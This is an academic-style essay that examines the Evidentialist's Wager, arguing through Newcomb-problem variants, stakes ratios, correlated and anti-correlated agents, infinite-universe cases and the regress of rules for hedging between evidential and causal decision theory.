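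CDT's stakes are $10,000, because she cannot affect the prediction or her twin. For EDT, her own donation has an expected value of $19,800 if she takes one box and $10,200 if she takes both, a difference of $9,600. But taking one box is also evidence that her twin will take one box, which halves that benefit. EDT's stakes are therefore $4,800, and r is 0.48. The threshold is about 68%, so an agent who is 60% confident in EDT should take both boxes, as CDT recommends.

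Evil Twin shows that CDT can win on the shared scale, but High-Stakes Predictor II had already shown this, since a million lives were at stake on CDT and only a stick of gum on EDT. The contrast with population ethics is weaker than claimed. If a policy doubled the population and halved average happiness, total happiness would stay the same, so nothing would be at stake on the total view and a great deal on the average view. Hedden himself observes that either view can swamp the other, depending on how much the population grows.

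A better reply, from *Moral Uncertainty*, is that swamping does not show that a comparison is mistaken. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the blast might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done the calculations, even a small chance of this outweighed everything else in the decision. It would have been silly to respond that the end of the world must matter less if Teller was right. Similarly, if EDT's stakes are usually higher because of what the agent believes about other people's choices, that is a fact about her situation and does not show that the scale is biased. Whether tiny credences in enormous stakes should ever settle a decision is a separate question, which also arises for ordinary risks.

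### Is a bad choice equally bad on both theories?

The shared value function assigns values to outcomes, but MEV adds up the values of *acts*. One could accept that a saved life is equally good whichever theory is correct, and still doubt that giving up one life's worth of EEV, if EDT is correct, is as serious a mistake as giving up one life's worth of CEV, if CDT is correct. The first mistake is failing to choose the act that would be the best news, and the second is failing to do as much good as one could. Tarsney, writing about moral theories with different ideas of what a reason is, observes that we can compare two quantities only if they are quantities of the same thing. He warns that comparing these theories' "reasons" may be like comparing the gravity of a political crisis with the gravity of a moon.

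We can answer this doubt by considering an ordinary choice. An agent who turns down a free $1,000 when there is no predictor makes a mistake according to both theories. Suppose the mistake is equally serious on both. According to CDT, leaving the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem is exactly as bad as this ordinary mistake. According to EDT, taking both boxes is 999 times as bad. The stakes ratio is therefore 999 again, with k equal to 1. A critic who accepts that each theory measures mistakes by the expected value lost would have to claim that the ordinary mistake is more serious on one theory than on the other.

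*Moral Uncertainty* describes how two theories could differ in this way. Sophie once thought that her friends and family mattered more than strangers, and now thinks that everyone matters equally. She might have decided either that personal relationships add no value, so her friends matter less than she thought, or that everyone is her kin, so strangers matter more. These two views rank every act in the same order, but more is at stake on the second, which MacAskill and colleagues call an amplified version of the first.

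If CDT had an amplified version, a little credence in that version could make a large difference. Suppose an agent gives 90% of her credence in CDT to the usual version and 10% to a version whose stakes are 1,000 times as large. Her average k is then 100.9, and her threshold in the standard Newcomb problem rises from 0.1% to about 9%. But if she divides her credence in EDT in the same way, EDT's stakes grow by the same factor and the threshold returns to 0.1%. To justify a different threshold, she needs a reason to amplify one theory more than the other.

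It is hard to see what that reason would be. Sophie's two views disagree about what makes a person's welfare valuable, whereas EDT and CDT do not disagree about what makes outcomes valuable. A causalist might say that only the effects of an act can give a real reason to do it, but this is the claim that CDT is correct. Her credence in CDT already accounts for that claim, so including it in the scale would count it twice.

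Nozick's pluralism might supply a reason. *Moral Uncertainty* describes Abel, who is unsure whether only pleasure matters, only achievement matters, or both do. He is sure how the two would weigh against each other if both mattered, and uses that rate to compare the first two views. An agent with some credence in Nozick's view could do the same for EDT and CDT. If she thought causal value would deserve twice the weight of evidential value were both legitimate, she could set k to 2. This would raise her threshold in the standard problem only from 0.1% to 0.2%. An agent with a 10% credence in EDT would take both boxes only if she gave causal value more than 111 times the weight of evidential value.

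No critic of the Wager appears to have developed this objection in print. MacAskill and colleagues come close in a footnote, where they suggest treating evidential and causal utilitarianism as two distinct moral theories, as one might treat risk-neutral and risk-averse utilitarianism. They suggest this to explain what kind of "ought" applies to an agent who is unsure between EDT and CDT. But if the two are distinct moral theories, they could assign the same value to every outcome and still differ on how wrong it is to choose badly.

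## Why do the stakes tend to favour evidential decision theory for an altruistic agent?

Even on a shared scale, which theory has more at stake depends on the decision. EDT has more at stake in the standard Newcomb problem only because the opaque box might hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. An altruist can expect EDT's stakes to be higher more generally, because many other agents elsewhere are probably making choices like hers.

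"The Evidentialist's Wager", by MacAskill and colleagues, argues that an altruistic agent should usually follow evidential decision theory (EDT). Its distinctive premise is that the stakes tend to be higher for such an agent if EDT is true. The other two premises are familiar: she should give EDT some credence, and she should hedge when much more is at stake under one theory than the other.

MacAskill came up with the central argument, and Vallinder developed it and led the writing. Oesterheld, Shulman and Treutlein had each discovered it independently. MacAskill and colleagues circulated it as a working paper in 2019, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published it in 2021.

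The idea that distant agents matter in this way is a little older. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) started from what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, cooperating with an opponent who reasons as you do because your cooperation makes his more likely. It applied this to civilizations elsewhere in a very large universe. If we take their values into account, they are more likely to take ours into account. *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (Treutlein, 2018) then offered arguments for the view that this should affect what people do.

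### One dose for certain, or perhaps ten

In Moral Newcomb, box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a predictor expected the agent to take only box B, and is otherwise empty. She can take box B or both boxes, each dose saves one life, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. The evidential values are

EEV(one box) = 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9 lives

EEV(both boxes) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 lives

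EDT's stakes are therefore 8.8 lives. CDT's stakes are one life, because taking box A as well saves one more person whatever box B contains. The stakes ratio r is 8.8 and the threshold credence is 1/9.8, or about 10%. An agent with a 1% credence in EDT should take both boxes if hers is the only choice that matters.

### Adding the other agents

Now suppose the agent has an exact copy on a distant planet who faces the same problem, with his own boxes and predictor, and always chooses as she does. If she takes one box, she should expect him to take one too, and the two of them to save 19.8 lives in total. If she takes both, she should expect them to save 2.2. This doubles EDT's stakes to 17.6 lives.

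CDT's stakes have not changed. Her choice has no effect on what her copy does, so the number of lives she expects him to save adds equally to the CEV of both acts and cancels out when she compares them.

Real agents are not exact copies, but a weaker correlation also counts. Let n be the number of other agents facing the same problem, and let d be the difference her choice makes to how likely she thinks each of them is to take one box. Each of these agents then adds d × 8.8 lives to EDT's stakes, and since CDT's stakes are one life,

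r = 8.8 × (1 + n × d)

For an agent with a 1% credence in EDT, taking one box has the higher MEV when r is above 99. That is 11.25 times the original 8.8, so n × d must exceed 10.25. MacAskill and colleagues suppose that her choice makes each of the others one percentage point more likely to take one box, so the two acts have equal MEV when there are 1,025 others. The table uses the same one-point correlation.

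| Number of other agents | EDT's stakes (lives) | CDT's stakes (lives) | Threshold credence in EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 17.6 | 1 | 5.4% |
| 1,025 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 889 | 1 | 0.11% |
| 1,000,000 | 88,009 | 1 | 0.0011% |

All of this follows from the formulas, given the shared scale and the assumption that lives saved far away count as much as lives saved nearby. The formulas do not determine the values of n and d.

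### How many correlated agents are there?

To argue that n is large, MacAskill and colleagues rely mainly on the number of future people. They cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth could sustain 10<sup>16</sup> more lives of normal length, and his much larger estimates for a future in which people settle space or live as digital minds. If there are 10<sup>16</sup> future people, an agent with a 1% credence in EDT would take one box even if only about one in ten trillion of them faced a similar problem with a one-point correlation.

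These figures describe how many people there *could* be. Humanity might die out soon, and even if it does not, nobody knows how often future people will face a choice like Moral Newcomb. MacAskill and colleagues accept that reasonable people will disagree about this, though they think their numbers are conservative. They also point out that anyone who rejects the Wager only because she expects too few correlated agents has already made a surprising concession that her beliefs about people in the distant future bear on what she should do with two boxes today.

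The one-point correlation is an illustration too, but we can make a rough guess at d. Suppose an agent starts with no idea what share of people take one box, sees how 1,000 people choose, and regards herself as one more draw from the same population. By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a proportion from a sample, her own choice moves her estimate for the next person by about a tenth of a percentage point. She would therefore need about 10,000 correlated agents instead of 1,025. People who think much as she does would be more strongly correlated with her, so the true requirement might be lower, but even 10,000 is far smaller than 10<sup>16</sup>.

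One objection is that the agent's choice isn't evidence about anybody else, because she may already have learned all she can by noticing which way she is inclined. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, replies that similar agents resemble her in how they *act on* their inclinations as well as in having them. She learns how she acts on an inclination only by acting on it. This seems right if she is still undecided, but it is less convincing if she already knows what she will do, since her choice would then tell her little.

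MacAskill and colleagues claim that the Moral Newcomb argument extends to other decisions where the theories disagree. Wilkinson's work suggests that correlated agents can produce such disagreements even without a predictor. Suppose an altruist can either save one person for certain or take a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. The gamble saves slightly more people on average, but she may prefer the certain rescue if she is averse to risk. Suppose also that 1,000 perfectly correlated agents face the same choice. On CDT she is still choosing between one rescue and one gamble, but on EDT she is in effect choosing between 1,000 certain rescues and 1,000 gambles, and the gambles will mostly average out. If she values an outcome at the square root of the number of lives saved, a single gamble is worth much less than a single certain rescue, but 1,000 gambles are worth slightly more than 1,000 certain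 rescues.

Wilkinson concludes that an altruist who follows EDT must in practice be risk-neutral, and points out that anyone who finds this absurd can treat it as an argument against EDT. The correlations that raise EDT's stakes may therefore also reduce credence in it somewhat.

### Why selfish agents are largely exempt

If the agent only wants money for herself, her copies' winnings are worth nothing to her, and EDT's stakes stay the same however many copies she has. Wilkinson similarly distinguishes prudential choices, where we may ignore what happens to distant strangers, from moral choices, where we may not.

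A selfish agent can also have reason to take one box. In the standard Newcomb problem, her threshold, the credence in EDT above which she should take one box, can be as low as 0.1% even without correlated agents. Altruism makes a clearer difference in the balanced case, with its $20 and $10 boxes, where a selfish agent's threshold is 50%. If the money goes to charity instead, and 9,800 other people face the same choice and are each one percentage point more likely to take one box if the agent does, an altruist's threshold is 1%. With a 5% credence in EDT, the altruist would then take one box and the selfish agent would take both, only because the altruist also cares about the money from other people's choices.

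But few people are entirely selfish. Suppose someone gives a stranger's gain one-thousandth of the weight she gives her own. In the balanced case, she would need 9.8 million correlated agents instead of 9,800 to reach the same threshold. Far more people than that might live in the future, so even slight concern for strangers may be enough to reach it. This would not hold if her concern levelled off, so that a million distant gains mattered hardly more to her than a thousand.

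Correlation can also matter to a selfish agent when the other agents' choices affect *her*. In a prisoner's dilemma against someone who thinks as she does, her cooperating is evidence that he will cooperate too, which benefits her. But people in the distant future or in galaxies she will never hear from cannot do anything for her.

### Agents who do the opposite

So far every other agent has been likelier to take one box if she does. There might also be anti-correlated agents, who are likelier to take both. Let C be the total of n × d for the correlated agents, and A the corresponding total for the anti-correlated ones. The lives EDT counts in favour of taking one box are then

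8.8 × (1 + C − A)

If A is larger than C + 1, this is negative and EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, so there is nothing to hedge. If A is exactly C + 1, the anti-correlated agents cancel out the correlated ones and the agent herself. EDT is then indifferent, so even a small credence in CDT is enough to favour taking both boxes.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that exact cancellation would be a striking coincidence, and that an altruistic agent should expect correlated agents to outnumber anti-correlated ones unless she has some reason to think she is special. Wilkinson defends the same inference. Most of us know many people whose preferences and reasoning resemble ours. They often choose differently from us, but our choosing something is rarely evidence that they won't. This is a good reply, because people who reason alike are common, while a person who reliably did the opposite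 of what she did would need some explanation.

### Agents who want the opposite

Critics have raised a harder objection in online discussion of the Wager, about agents who choose as she does but want the opposite, such as the evil twin who gives to an anti-charity. Competition may favour agents who make decisions well, so those who survive may tend to reason alike. It is less obvious that competition favours any particular goals, because an intelligent agent could apparently have almost any goal. If evil twins are as common as good ones, the bad news about the evil twins offsets the good news about the good ones.

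The critics are right about this, though MacAskill and colleagues would again call an exact balance a coincidence. With so many agents in existence, they argue, one side will almost certainly be larger, so EDT's stakes will be large in one direction or the other. This does not answer the critics, because EEV depends on what the agent *expects*, and she may have no idea which side is larger. Suppose one side outnumbers the other by a million perfectly correlated agents, and she thinks each side equally likely to be the larger. The expected surplus of good twins is then zero, and EDT's stakes are 8.8 lives, the same as if she were alone.

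She only needs to think it slightly more likely than not that the good twins are in the majority. If she is 51% confident of this, the expected surplus is 20,000 and EDT's stakes rise to about 176,000 lives. She also has reasons to think it. She is herself an example of an agent who reasons as she does and has her values, and she may know of no agent who reasons the same way but has the opposite values. Evolved creatures may tend to prefer happiness to suffering even if they disagree about most other things. Agents who think alike about decisions may also be more likely to think alike about what is good.

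These considerations make it reasonable to lean towards good twins, but they are rather speculative grounds for a decision. At 49% confidence, EDT would recommend taking both boxes by about the same 176,000 lives. Changing a guess about the values of minds nobody has met by two percentage points would therefore reverse the recommendation of the theory that is supposed to dominate the choice. We can be more confident that EDT's stakes will be large than about which act they favour. In Moral Newcomb, wrongly assuming good twins would mean taking one box when both theories, given the facts, would recommend taking both.

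In other decisions, such as Evil Twin, correlated agents can make EDT's stakes *lower* than CDT's. This happens only if the other agents cancel out part of the good the altruist does, and either their correlation with her or the amounts they are choosing between are small enough that they don't outweigh that good. MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are rare.

### If the universe is infinite

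Several leading cosmological theories imply that the universe is infinite and that every physically possible arrangement of matter occurs infinitely often. If so, the agent has infinitely many exact copies facing the same decision. This creates an initial problem for EDT, even though it might seem to make the Wager unanswerable.

If she takes one box, infinitely many copies probably save ten lives each, whereas if she takes both, infinitely many probably save one each. The two totals are equal in ordinary arithmetic with infinite numbers, so EDT seems indifferent between the two choices.

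MacAskill and colleagues deal with this by using Expected Catching Up, a principle Frank Arntzenius proposed in 2014 as a modification of an earlier one by Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan. The principle compares acts by their expected value within a region of space and time that is centred on the agent and grows without limit. Act A is better than act B if A always has the higher expected value once the region is large enough. Taking one box is now better on EDT, because every sufficiently large region contains more lives saved if she and her copies all take one box.

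The same principle can compare acts by their MEV. As the region grows, it includes more of her copies, so EDT's stakes within it increase without limit while CDT's stakes remain one life. If her credence in EDT is one in a billion, taking one box has the higher MEV in any region with more than about 114 million copies, and in an infinite universe every region beyond a certain size has more than that. A smaller credence would require a larger region, but there is always one large enough, so any positive credence in EDT suffices. The choice of common scale also stops mattering, because a larger region would compensate even if a life counted for a billion times as much on CDT as on EDT.

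She doesn't have to be certain that the universe is infinite either. If she gives infinitely many copies a 1% chance, the expected number in each region is about a hundred times smaller, but the stakes still grow without limit.

An infinite universe would also contain infinitely many anti-correlated agents and evil twins. MacAskill and colleagues assume that correlated agents outnumber anti-correlated ones in every region beyond a certain size, but their conclusion also requires this surplus to grow without limit as the region gets larger. It would do so if correlated agents made up a steady majority everywhere. If the surplus stayed at three, for example, EDT's stakes would stop growing, and its recommendation would no longer win out when credence in EDT was small enough.

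#### The conflict with Pareto

Expected Catching Up has a serious drawback, which MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge. It conflicts with Pareto, the principle that if two worlds contain the same people and everyone is at least as well off in the first, then the first is at least as good, and it is better if someone is also better off in it. Two worlds are therefore equally good when they contain the same people and each person is equally well off in both.

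Suppose the people whom anti-correlated agents save were moved close to the agent, and the people whom correlated agents save were moved further away, without changing how well anyone fares. The growing region would reach the first group before the second, and Expected Catching Up would then favour taking both boxes. But according to Pareto, the move should make no difference, because it leaves nobody better or worse off. It is hard to believe that whether to take one box depends on where the beneficiaries are.

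Giving up Expected Catching Up to keep Pareto also has a drawback. Amanda Askell showed in 2018 that Pareto, together with some other very plausible assumptions, implies that a great many infinite worlds cannot be ranked against each other. MacAskill and colleagues therefore conclude only that anyone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably accept a view that supports the Wager. They mention two such views besides Expected Catching Up. One represents infinite amounts of value with hyperreal numbers, which can be larger or smaller than one another even when they are infinite. The other discounts value by distance, and supports the Wager only if the discount is not too steep.

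Some readers will see the infinite version as a reason to distrust the method. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, calls a decision rule fanatical if it lets tiny chances of enormous payoffs dominate a person's choices, and argues that maximizing expected value across moral theories is fanatical. The infinite Wager has the same feature, since someone almost certain that EDT is false would still have to follow it. Baker adds that other theories may have infinite stakes too. If one of them favoured the opposite act, the agent might be unable to calculate an expected value for either act.

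The finite version is less exposed to this objection because it can work with a credence of 1%, and few people would call it fanatical to take seriously a 1% chance of saving many lives.

### Could EDT deserve no credence at all?

If any positive credence in EDT is enough for the stakes to favour it in an infinite universe, an agent who wants to keep following CDT might look for a reason to give EDT a credence of exactly zero. Some critics think XOR Blackmail, from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, provides one.

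A homeowner's house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A reliable predictor knows whether it does and how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter if the house is free of termites and she will pay, or if it has termites and she will refuse. She knows all this, and the letter arrives.

EDT recommends paying. Given the letter, if she pays, there are no termites and she loses $1,000, whereas if she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. Suppose that 1% of houses have them. People who would pay lose $1,000,000 in 1% of cases and $1,000 in the other 99%, an average of $10,990. Those who would refuse lose the same $1,000,000 in 1% of cases but nothing in the rest, so they lose only $10,000 on average.

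*All of Heighn's Comments + Replies* calls this perhaps the clearest counterexample to EDT. One commenter replied that EDT is right, because once the letter has arrived, the only possibilities left are paying and having no termites, or refusing and having them. An evidentialist can say that this is the decision the homeowner actually faces, and that the averages apply to an earlier one. Still, it is uncomfortable to recommend a payment that makes people poorer on average and has no effect on whether they have termites.

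Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think XOR Blackmail counts against EDT and offer a case they consider stronger, partly because it needs no predictor. John's captors toss a coin. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. They show him a light in each of two rounds and erase his memory after the first. Green indicates heads and red indicates tails, and the light matches the coin 90% of the time. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, regardless of how the coin landed. He is certain that he will decide the same way every time.

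John sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, his chance of torture is 90%. If he is someone who pays, this might be the second round, and the light might be red only because he rigged it, so his chance of torture is between 50% and 90%. EDT therefore recommends paying, although the coin has already landed and paying the dollar only makes the red light less informative. Isaacs and Levinstein say that John would be playing the ostrich. They concede that their reasoning fails on one disputed view about how to update beliefs when one doesn't know what time it is.

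These are good reasons to lower one's credence in EDT, but they don't seem to justify lowering it to zero. That would require certainty that one's intuitions about the examples are correct and that no evidentialist reply could succeed. CDT has its own problem cases, such as the Psychopath Button, and abandoning every theory with a clear counterexample might leave one with no theory at all.

If the examples reduced her credence from 1% to 0.1%, the finite Wager would need about 11,250 agents with a one-point correlation instead of 1,025. That increase matters, but it is small compared with the uncertainty about how many such agents exist. The lower credence would make no difference in the infinite version.

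Rejecting EDT completely might not be enough to escape the Wager. MacAskill and colleagues point out that the Wager works for any theory that sometimes disagrees with CDT and takes account of non-causal correlations between agents. Functional decision theory is one such theory, and it recommends refusing to pay in both XOR Blackmail and John's case while still recommending one box in Newcomb's problem. An agent persuaded by the counterexamples could therefore move all her credence in EDT to functional decision theory and still face much the same argument. She might have to count fewer agents, because functional decision theory counts only those whose choices depend on the same decision procedure as her own, whereas EDT counts anyone whose choice is correlated with hers for any reason.

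## Is hedging between decision theories justified, and which rule should govern it?

So far we have assumed that an agent who is unsure between EDT and CDT should maximize MEV. Some philosophers think that her uncertainty about the correct theory doesn't affect what she ought to do. Others think she should follow whichever theory she finds more likely, however much is at stake according to the other. If she is also unsure which of these views is right, she may seem to need another rule for choosing between them.

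### When one theory is indifferent

MacAskill and colleagues start with two cases in which something is at stake according to only one of the theories. In Almost Equal Amounts, box A holds $980,000. Box B holds $1 million if a 99% reliable predictor expected the agent to take only box B, and is otherwise empty. Empty Box is the same except that box A holds nothing. As before, q is the agent's credence that box B holds the million.

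| Case | Act | EEV | CEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost Equal Amounts | Take one box | $990,000 | q × $1,000,000 |
| Almost Equal Amounts | Take both boxes | $990,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $980,000 |
| Empty Box | Take one box | $990,000 | q × $1,000,000 |
| Empty Box | Take both boxes | $10,000 | q × $1,000,000 |

Suppose she faces Almost Equal Amounts with a 90% credence in EDT. If EDT is correct, she loses nothing by taking both boxes, and if CDT is correct, she loses $980,000 by taking only one. It seems clear that she should take both. Suppose instead that she faces Empty Box with a 90% credence in CDT. By the same reasoning, she should take one box, which costs her nothing if CDT is correct and gains her $980,000 if EDT is.

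Neither theory supports both of these verdicts, because EDT permits either act in Almost Equal Amounts and CDT permits either act in Empty Box. If she ought to take both boxes in the first case and one in the second, there must be some sense of "ought" that depends on her credences in the two theories.

This does not yet show that she should hedge. Under a rule called My Favourite Option, she should choose the act most likely to be permissible. In Almost Equal Amounts, taking both boxes is permissible on either theory, while taking one is permissible only if EDT is correct, which she thinks is 90% likely. The rule therefore recommends taking both boxes there. It recommends taking one box in Empty Box, and it gives no weight to how much money is involved in either case.

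If we take a single dollar out of box A in Almost Equal Amounts, My Favourite Option and MEV recommend different choices. EDT now favours taking one box by $1, and CDT favours taking both by $979,999. My Favourite Option recommends one box because EDT is still 90% likely. MEV recommends both because the stakes, multiplied by each theory's probability, are 90 cents for EDT and about $98,000 for CDT.

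MacAskill and colleagues accept that these cases, like their argument that she should pay a few dollars to learn which theory is correct, support only the weaker claim that her uncertainty matters. But they think anyone who accepts that claim should probably accept hedging too, because most resistance to hedging comes from doubts about comparing theories, and EDT and CDT are unusually easy to compare. The missing dollar supports their view, since it would be odd if she should take both boxes when EDT is indifferent, but give up a 10% chance of being $979,999 better off as soon as EDT favours taking one box by a dollar.

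A more general argument for hedging comes from Makins (2025), who points out in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* that we don't use one decision procedure for doubts about the weather and another for doubts about elections, so we would need a reason to treat doubts about morality differently. People wear seatbelts even though they probably won't crash, and someone who thinks eating meat is probably fine might likewise avoid it in case it is seriously wrong.

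Makins adds that this sensitivity to stakes also lets an improbable moral theory swamp the others. He suggests replacing the value a theory gives an act with how much the agent would want to perform the act if the theory were true. This would probably make less difference for decision theories, because EDT and CDT already use the agent's own values. When EDT swamps CDT in the Evidentialist's Wager, it is because the agent cares about a great many people whose fates are correlated with her choice.

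### Should she simply follow the correct theory?

Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden have each argued that moral uncertainty makes no difference to what a person ought to do. Tarsney calls this view first-order externalism in *Metanormative Regress*. It implies that someone ought to eat factory-farmed meat if doing so is in fact permissible and slightly better for her than any other diet, even if good arguments have convinced her that it is almost certainly seriously wrong.

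The corresponding view about decision theory is that an agent ought to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if CDT is correct, even if she has excellent reasons to be 99% confident in EDT. She can't use the advice, because she doesn't know which theory is correct. MacAskill compares this advice to telling a doctor to prescribe whichever drug will cure the patient.

Weatherson replies that every theory eventually holds people to a standard they might sincerely reject. This is a good point, because an agent who rejects hedging can't use the advice to hedge either. He also thinks it better for that standard to concern what is valuable in the world than the technicalities of resolving uncertainty, but this is less persuasive against someone choosing between EDT and CDT. Someone torn between two moral theories may have to care about doing the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, whereas an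 agent unsure about EDT and CDT can care about saving lives throughout, since the two don't disagree about the value of a life.

### Should she follow the likelier theory?

In 2014, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended My Favourite Theory, the view that people facing moral uncertainty should act on the theory in which they have the most credence. If the same rule is applied to decision theory, an agent with a 10% credence in EDT should take both boxes even in High-Stakes Predictor I, where a million lives are at stake according to EDT and a stick of gum according to CDT.

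My Favourite Theory avoids comparing the stakes, but it needs a criterion for what counts as a single theory. Gustafsson and Torpman treat two theories as versions of the same one only if the agent is certain she will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill objects that someone could have 99% credence in commonsense morality, divided among hundreds of versions that disagree about details, and 1% in classical utilitarianism. If each version had less than 1%, My Favourite Theory would always require her to do what utilitarianism recommends.

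CDT also comes in several versions. Suppose an agent has 40% credence in EDT and 20% in each of three versions of CDT, which disagree only in unusual cases she might one day face. Her favourite theory is EDT, so she takes one box in Newcomb's problem, although she is 60% sure that she should take both.

Tarsney describes a repaired version of the rule, in which an agent groups together the theories whose values she can compare, hedges within each group, and follows the group with the highest total credence. But EDT and CDT belong in the same group if they share a value function, so the agent would hedge between them. Gustafsson has also come to doubt the original rule, as his argument about series of choices showed.

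### Two senses of "rationally ought"

People who hedge between moral theories often distinguish what someone *morally* ought to do, which depends on the correct moral theory, from what she *rationally* ought to do, which depends on her credences. In an example of MacAskill's, Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but isn't sure. If she is right, ordering the foie gras isn't morally wrong, but it is still irrational because she risks doing wrong for no benefit.

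This distinction doesn't help with EDT and CDT, because they are already theories of what one rationally ought to do. If CDT is correct, an agent with a 10% credence in EDT rationally ought to take both boxes in the standard Newcomb problem. If she should maximize MEV, she rationally ought to take only one. These conclusions contradict each other unless "rationally ought" has two senses.

MacAskill accepts that "rational" has two senses, and notes that ordinary decision theories are more idealized than theories about how to choose between them. One could say that EDT and CDT describe what is rational for an agent with no doubts about decision theory, while MEV describes what is rational for an agent with doubts. A critic might reply that a theory of rational choice ought to apply to real agents, who have doubts. MEV would then be a rival to CDT, as Nozick's view is, rather than a guide to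 using it.

MacAskill and colleagues leave this problem open. They suggest treating evidential and causal utilitarianism as two moral theories, which would restore the usual distinction, but only for agents choosing on moral grounds. Still, anyone who shares their verdicts about Almost Equal Amounts and Empty Box needs a second sense of "ought", even without accepting MEV.

### Causal and evidential versions of the rule

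MEV is an expected value, so we can also calculate it in a causal or an evidential way. Let D be a decision theory and V<sub>D</sub>(A) the value that D gives to act A. The two versions are

Causal MEV(A) = the sum, over every D, of Cr(A ⇒ D) × V<sub>D</sub>(A)

Evidential MEV(A) = the sum, over every D, of Cr(D | A) × V<sub>D</sub>(A)

Taking one box can't affect which decision theory is correct, so Cr(A ⇒ D) is the agent's credence in D, and the causal version is the formula we have been using. The evidential version differs only when an act is evidence about which theory is correct. Such cases are rare, but MacAskill constructs one, the Meta Newcomb Problem.

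Sophie can see that the transparent box holds a wish that would save a million lives. She is almost certain that the opaque box holds wishes that would save two million, but also almost certain that it is empty if she takes both boxes. The approximate values, in millions of lives, are as follows.

| | Value according to EDT | Value according to CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 2 | 2 |
| Take both boxes | 1 | 3 |

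Sophie has 51% credence in EDT and 49% in CDT. She thinks that what people do in Newcomb problems is good evidence about which theory is correct, and that she is a typical person. Her credence in EDT will rise to 52% if she takes one box and fall to 40% if she takes both.

| | Causal MEV | Evidential MEV |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 2 = 2 | 0.52 × 2 + 0.48 × 2 = 2 |
| Take both boxes | 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98 | 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 3 = 2.2 |

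The causal version therefore recommends one box and the evidential version recommends both. If she takes both, she should expect to save about one million lives instead of two million. MacAskill points out that this reverses the "Why Ain'cha Rich?" argument, because an agent who follows the evidential version foreseeably ends up with less. He concludes that the correct version of MEV is very plausibly causal. He also takes this as some evidence against EDT itself, since it would be odd for the right approach to be causal at one level and evidential at the other.

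The example shows that "Why Ain'cha Rich?" can count against the evidential version, but it can count against the causal version too. Suppose Sophie had started with 49% in EDT and 51% in CDT, and her choice gave no evidence about either theory. Both versions would then recommend taking both boxes, by 2.02 to 2, and she would again expect to save one million lives instead of two. Any agent who gives CDT enough weight will sometimes take both boxes and end up with less. A causalist who rejects "Why Ain'cha Rich?" in the original Newcomb problem can hardly rely on it here.

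A better reason to prefer the causal version is that, under the evidential version, an act gains value by being evidence for a theory that values *every* act highly. If we subtract two million lives from the value CDT assigns to each act, CDT's stakes stay the same, and the causal version still favours one box, by 1.02 to 1. But the evidential version now also favours one box, by 1.04 to 1. The evidential version's recommendation is stable only if EDT and CDT share a zero point as well as a unit. The shared value function supplies a zero point, but it seems strange that an agent's choice should depend on where that point lies.

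The inference to EDT is weaker. An evidentialist could say that Sophie's choice is relevant evidence about how many lives she will save, but that learning which theory is correct does not save anyone. Few people would lower their credence in EDT by eleven percentage points because of one choice they made, so the two versions will nearly always agree in practice.

### The regress

An agent who maximizes MEV doesn't have to be certain of EDT or CDT, but she seems to need to be certain that she should maximize MEV. Suppose she has a 10% credence in EDT and faces the standard Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor. Maximizing MEV favours taking one box by $99,000. My Favourite Theory recommends following CDT, which favours taking both by $1,000. Suppose also that she is 20% confident that she should maximize MEV and 80% confident in My Favourite Theory.

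If she weighs these two rules by how much is at stake, taking one box wins by $19,800 to $800, but if she follows the rule she thinks more likely, she takes both boxes. She now has to choose between these two ways of settling on a rule, which is the same problem one level up. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume for the sake of their argument that it has some solution.

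Critics say it is arbitrary to take account of doubts about decision theories but not doubts about MEV. MacAskill replies that it would be just as arbitrary to take account of doubts about the world but not doubts about decision theories. He adds that the only way to avoid stopping at an arbitrary point would be to ignore all of the agent's uncertainty, which would mean giving up decision theory altogether.

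He also thinks she will often reach a level at which every rule she finds credible recommends the same act. For example, if an agent is unsure only between the causal and evidential versions of MEV, both will almost always recommend the same act. If the rules never agree, he says, there is no fact about which act is most rational, though there may be facts about which acts are not rational.

### A verdict that alternates forever

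MacAskill gives an example of how agreement might never come. At every level, Sophie has a credence of 18/23 in a risk-neutral rule, which maximizes expected value, and 5/23 in a risk-averse rule, which maximizes the expected square root of value. Each rule measures value from the worst available option. At the first level, the risk-neutral rule assigns 1 to act A and 0 to act B, while the risk-averse rule assigns 0 to A and 4 to B.

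One level up, the risk-neutral rule scores A at 18/23 and B at 20/23, so it favours B by 2/23. The risk-averse rule also scores A at 18/23 but scores B at 10/23, because the square root of 4 is 2, so it favours A by 8/23. MacAskill then resets each rule's worse option to zero and simplifies the units, so B leads by 1 on the risk-neutral rule and A leads by 4 on the risk-averse rule. This is the first level with A and B swapped. The next level swaps them back, and the alternation continues without end.

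The economist Philip Trammell has shown that under certain conditions the levels do converge on a definite value for each act. One condition is that these values are cardinal, meaning that the sizes of the differences between them are meaningful. MacAskill's example alternates because it changes the scale at every level. Suppose instead that both rules stay on the original scale, and that the risk-averse rule scores a gamble at the certain value it treats as equally good. At the second level, B's expected square root is 10/23, so the risk-averse rule scores B at (10/23)², or about 0.19.

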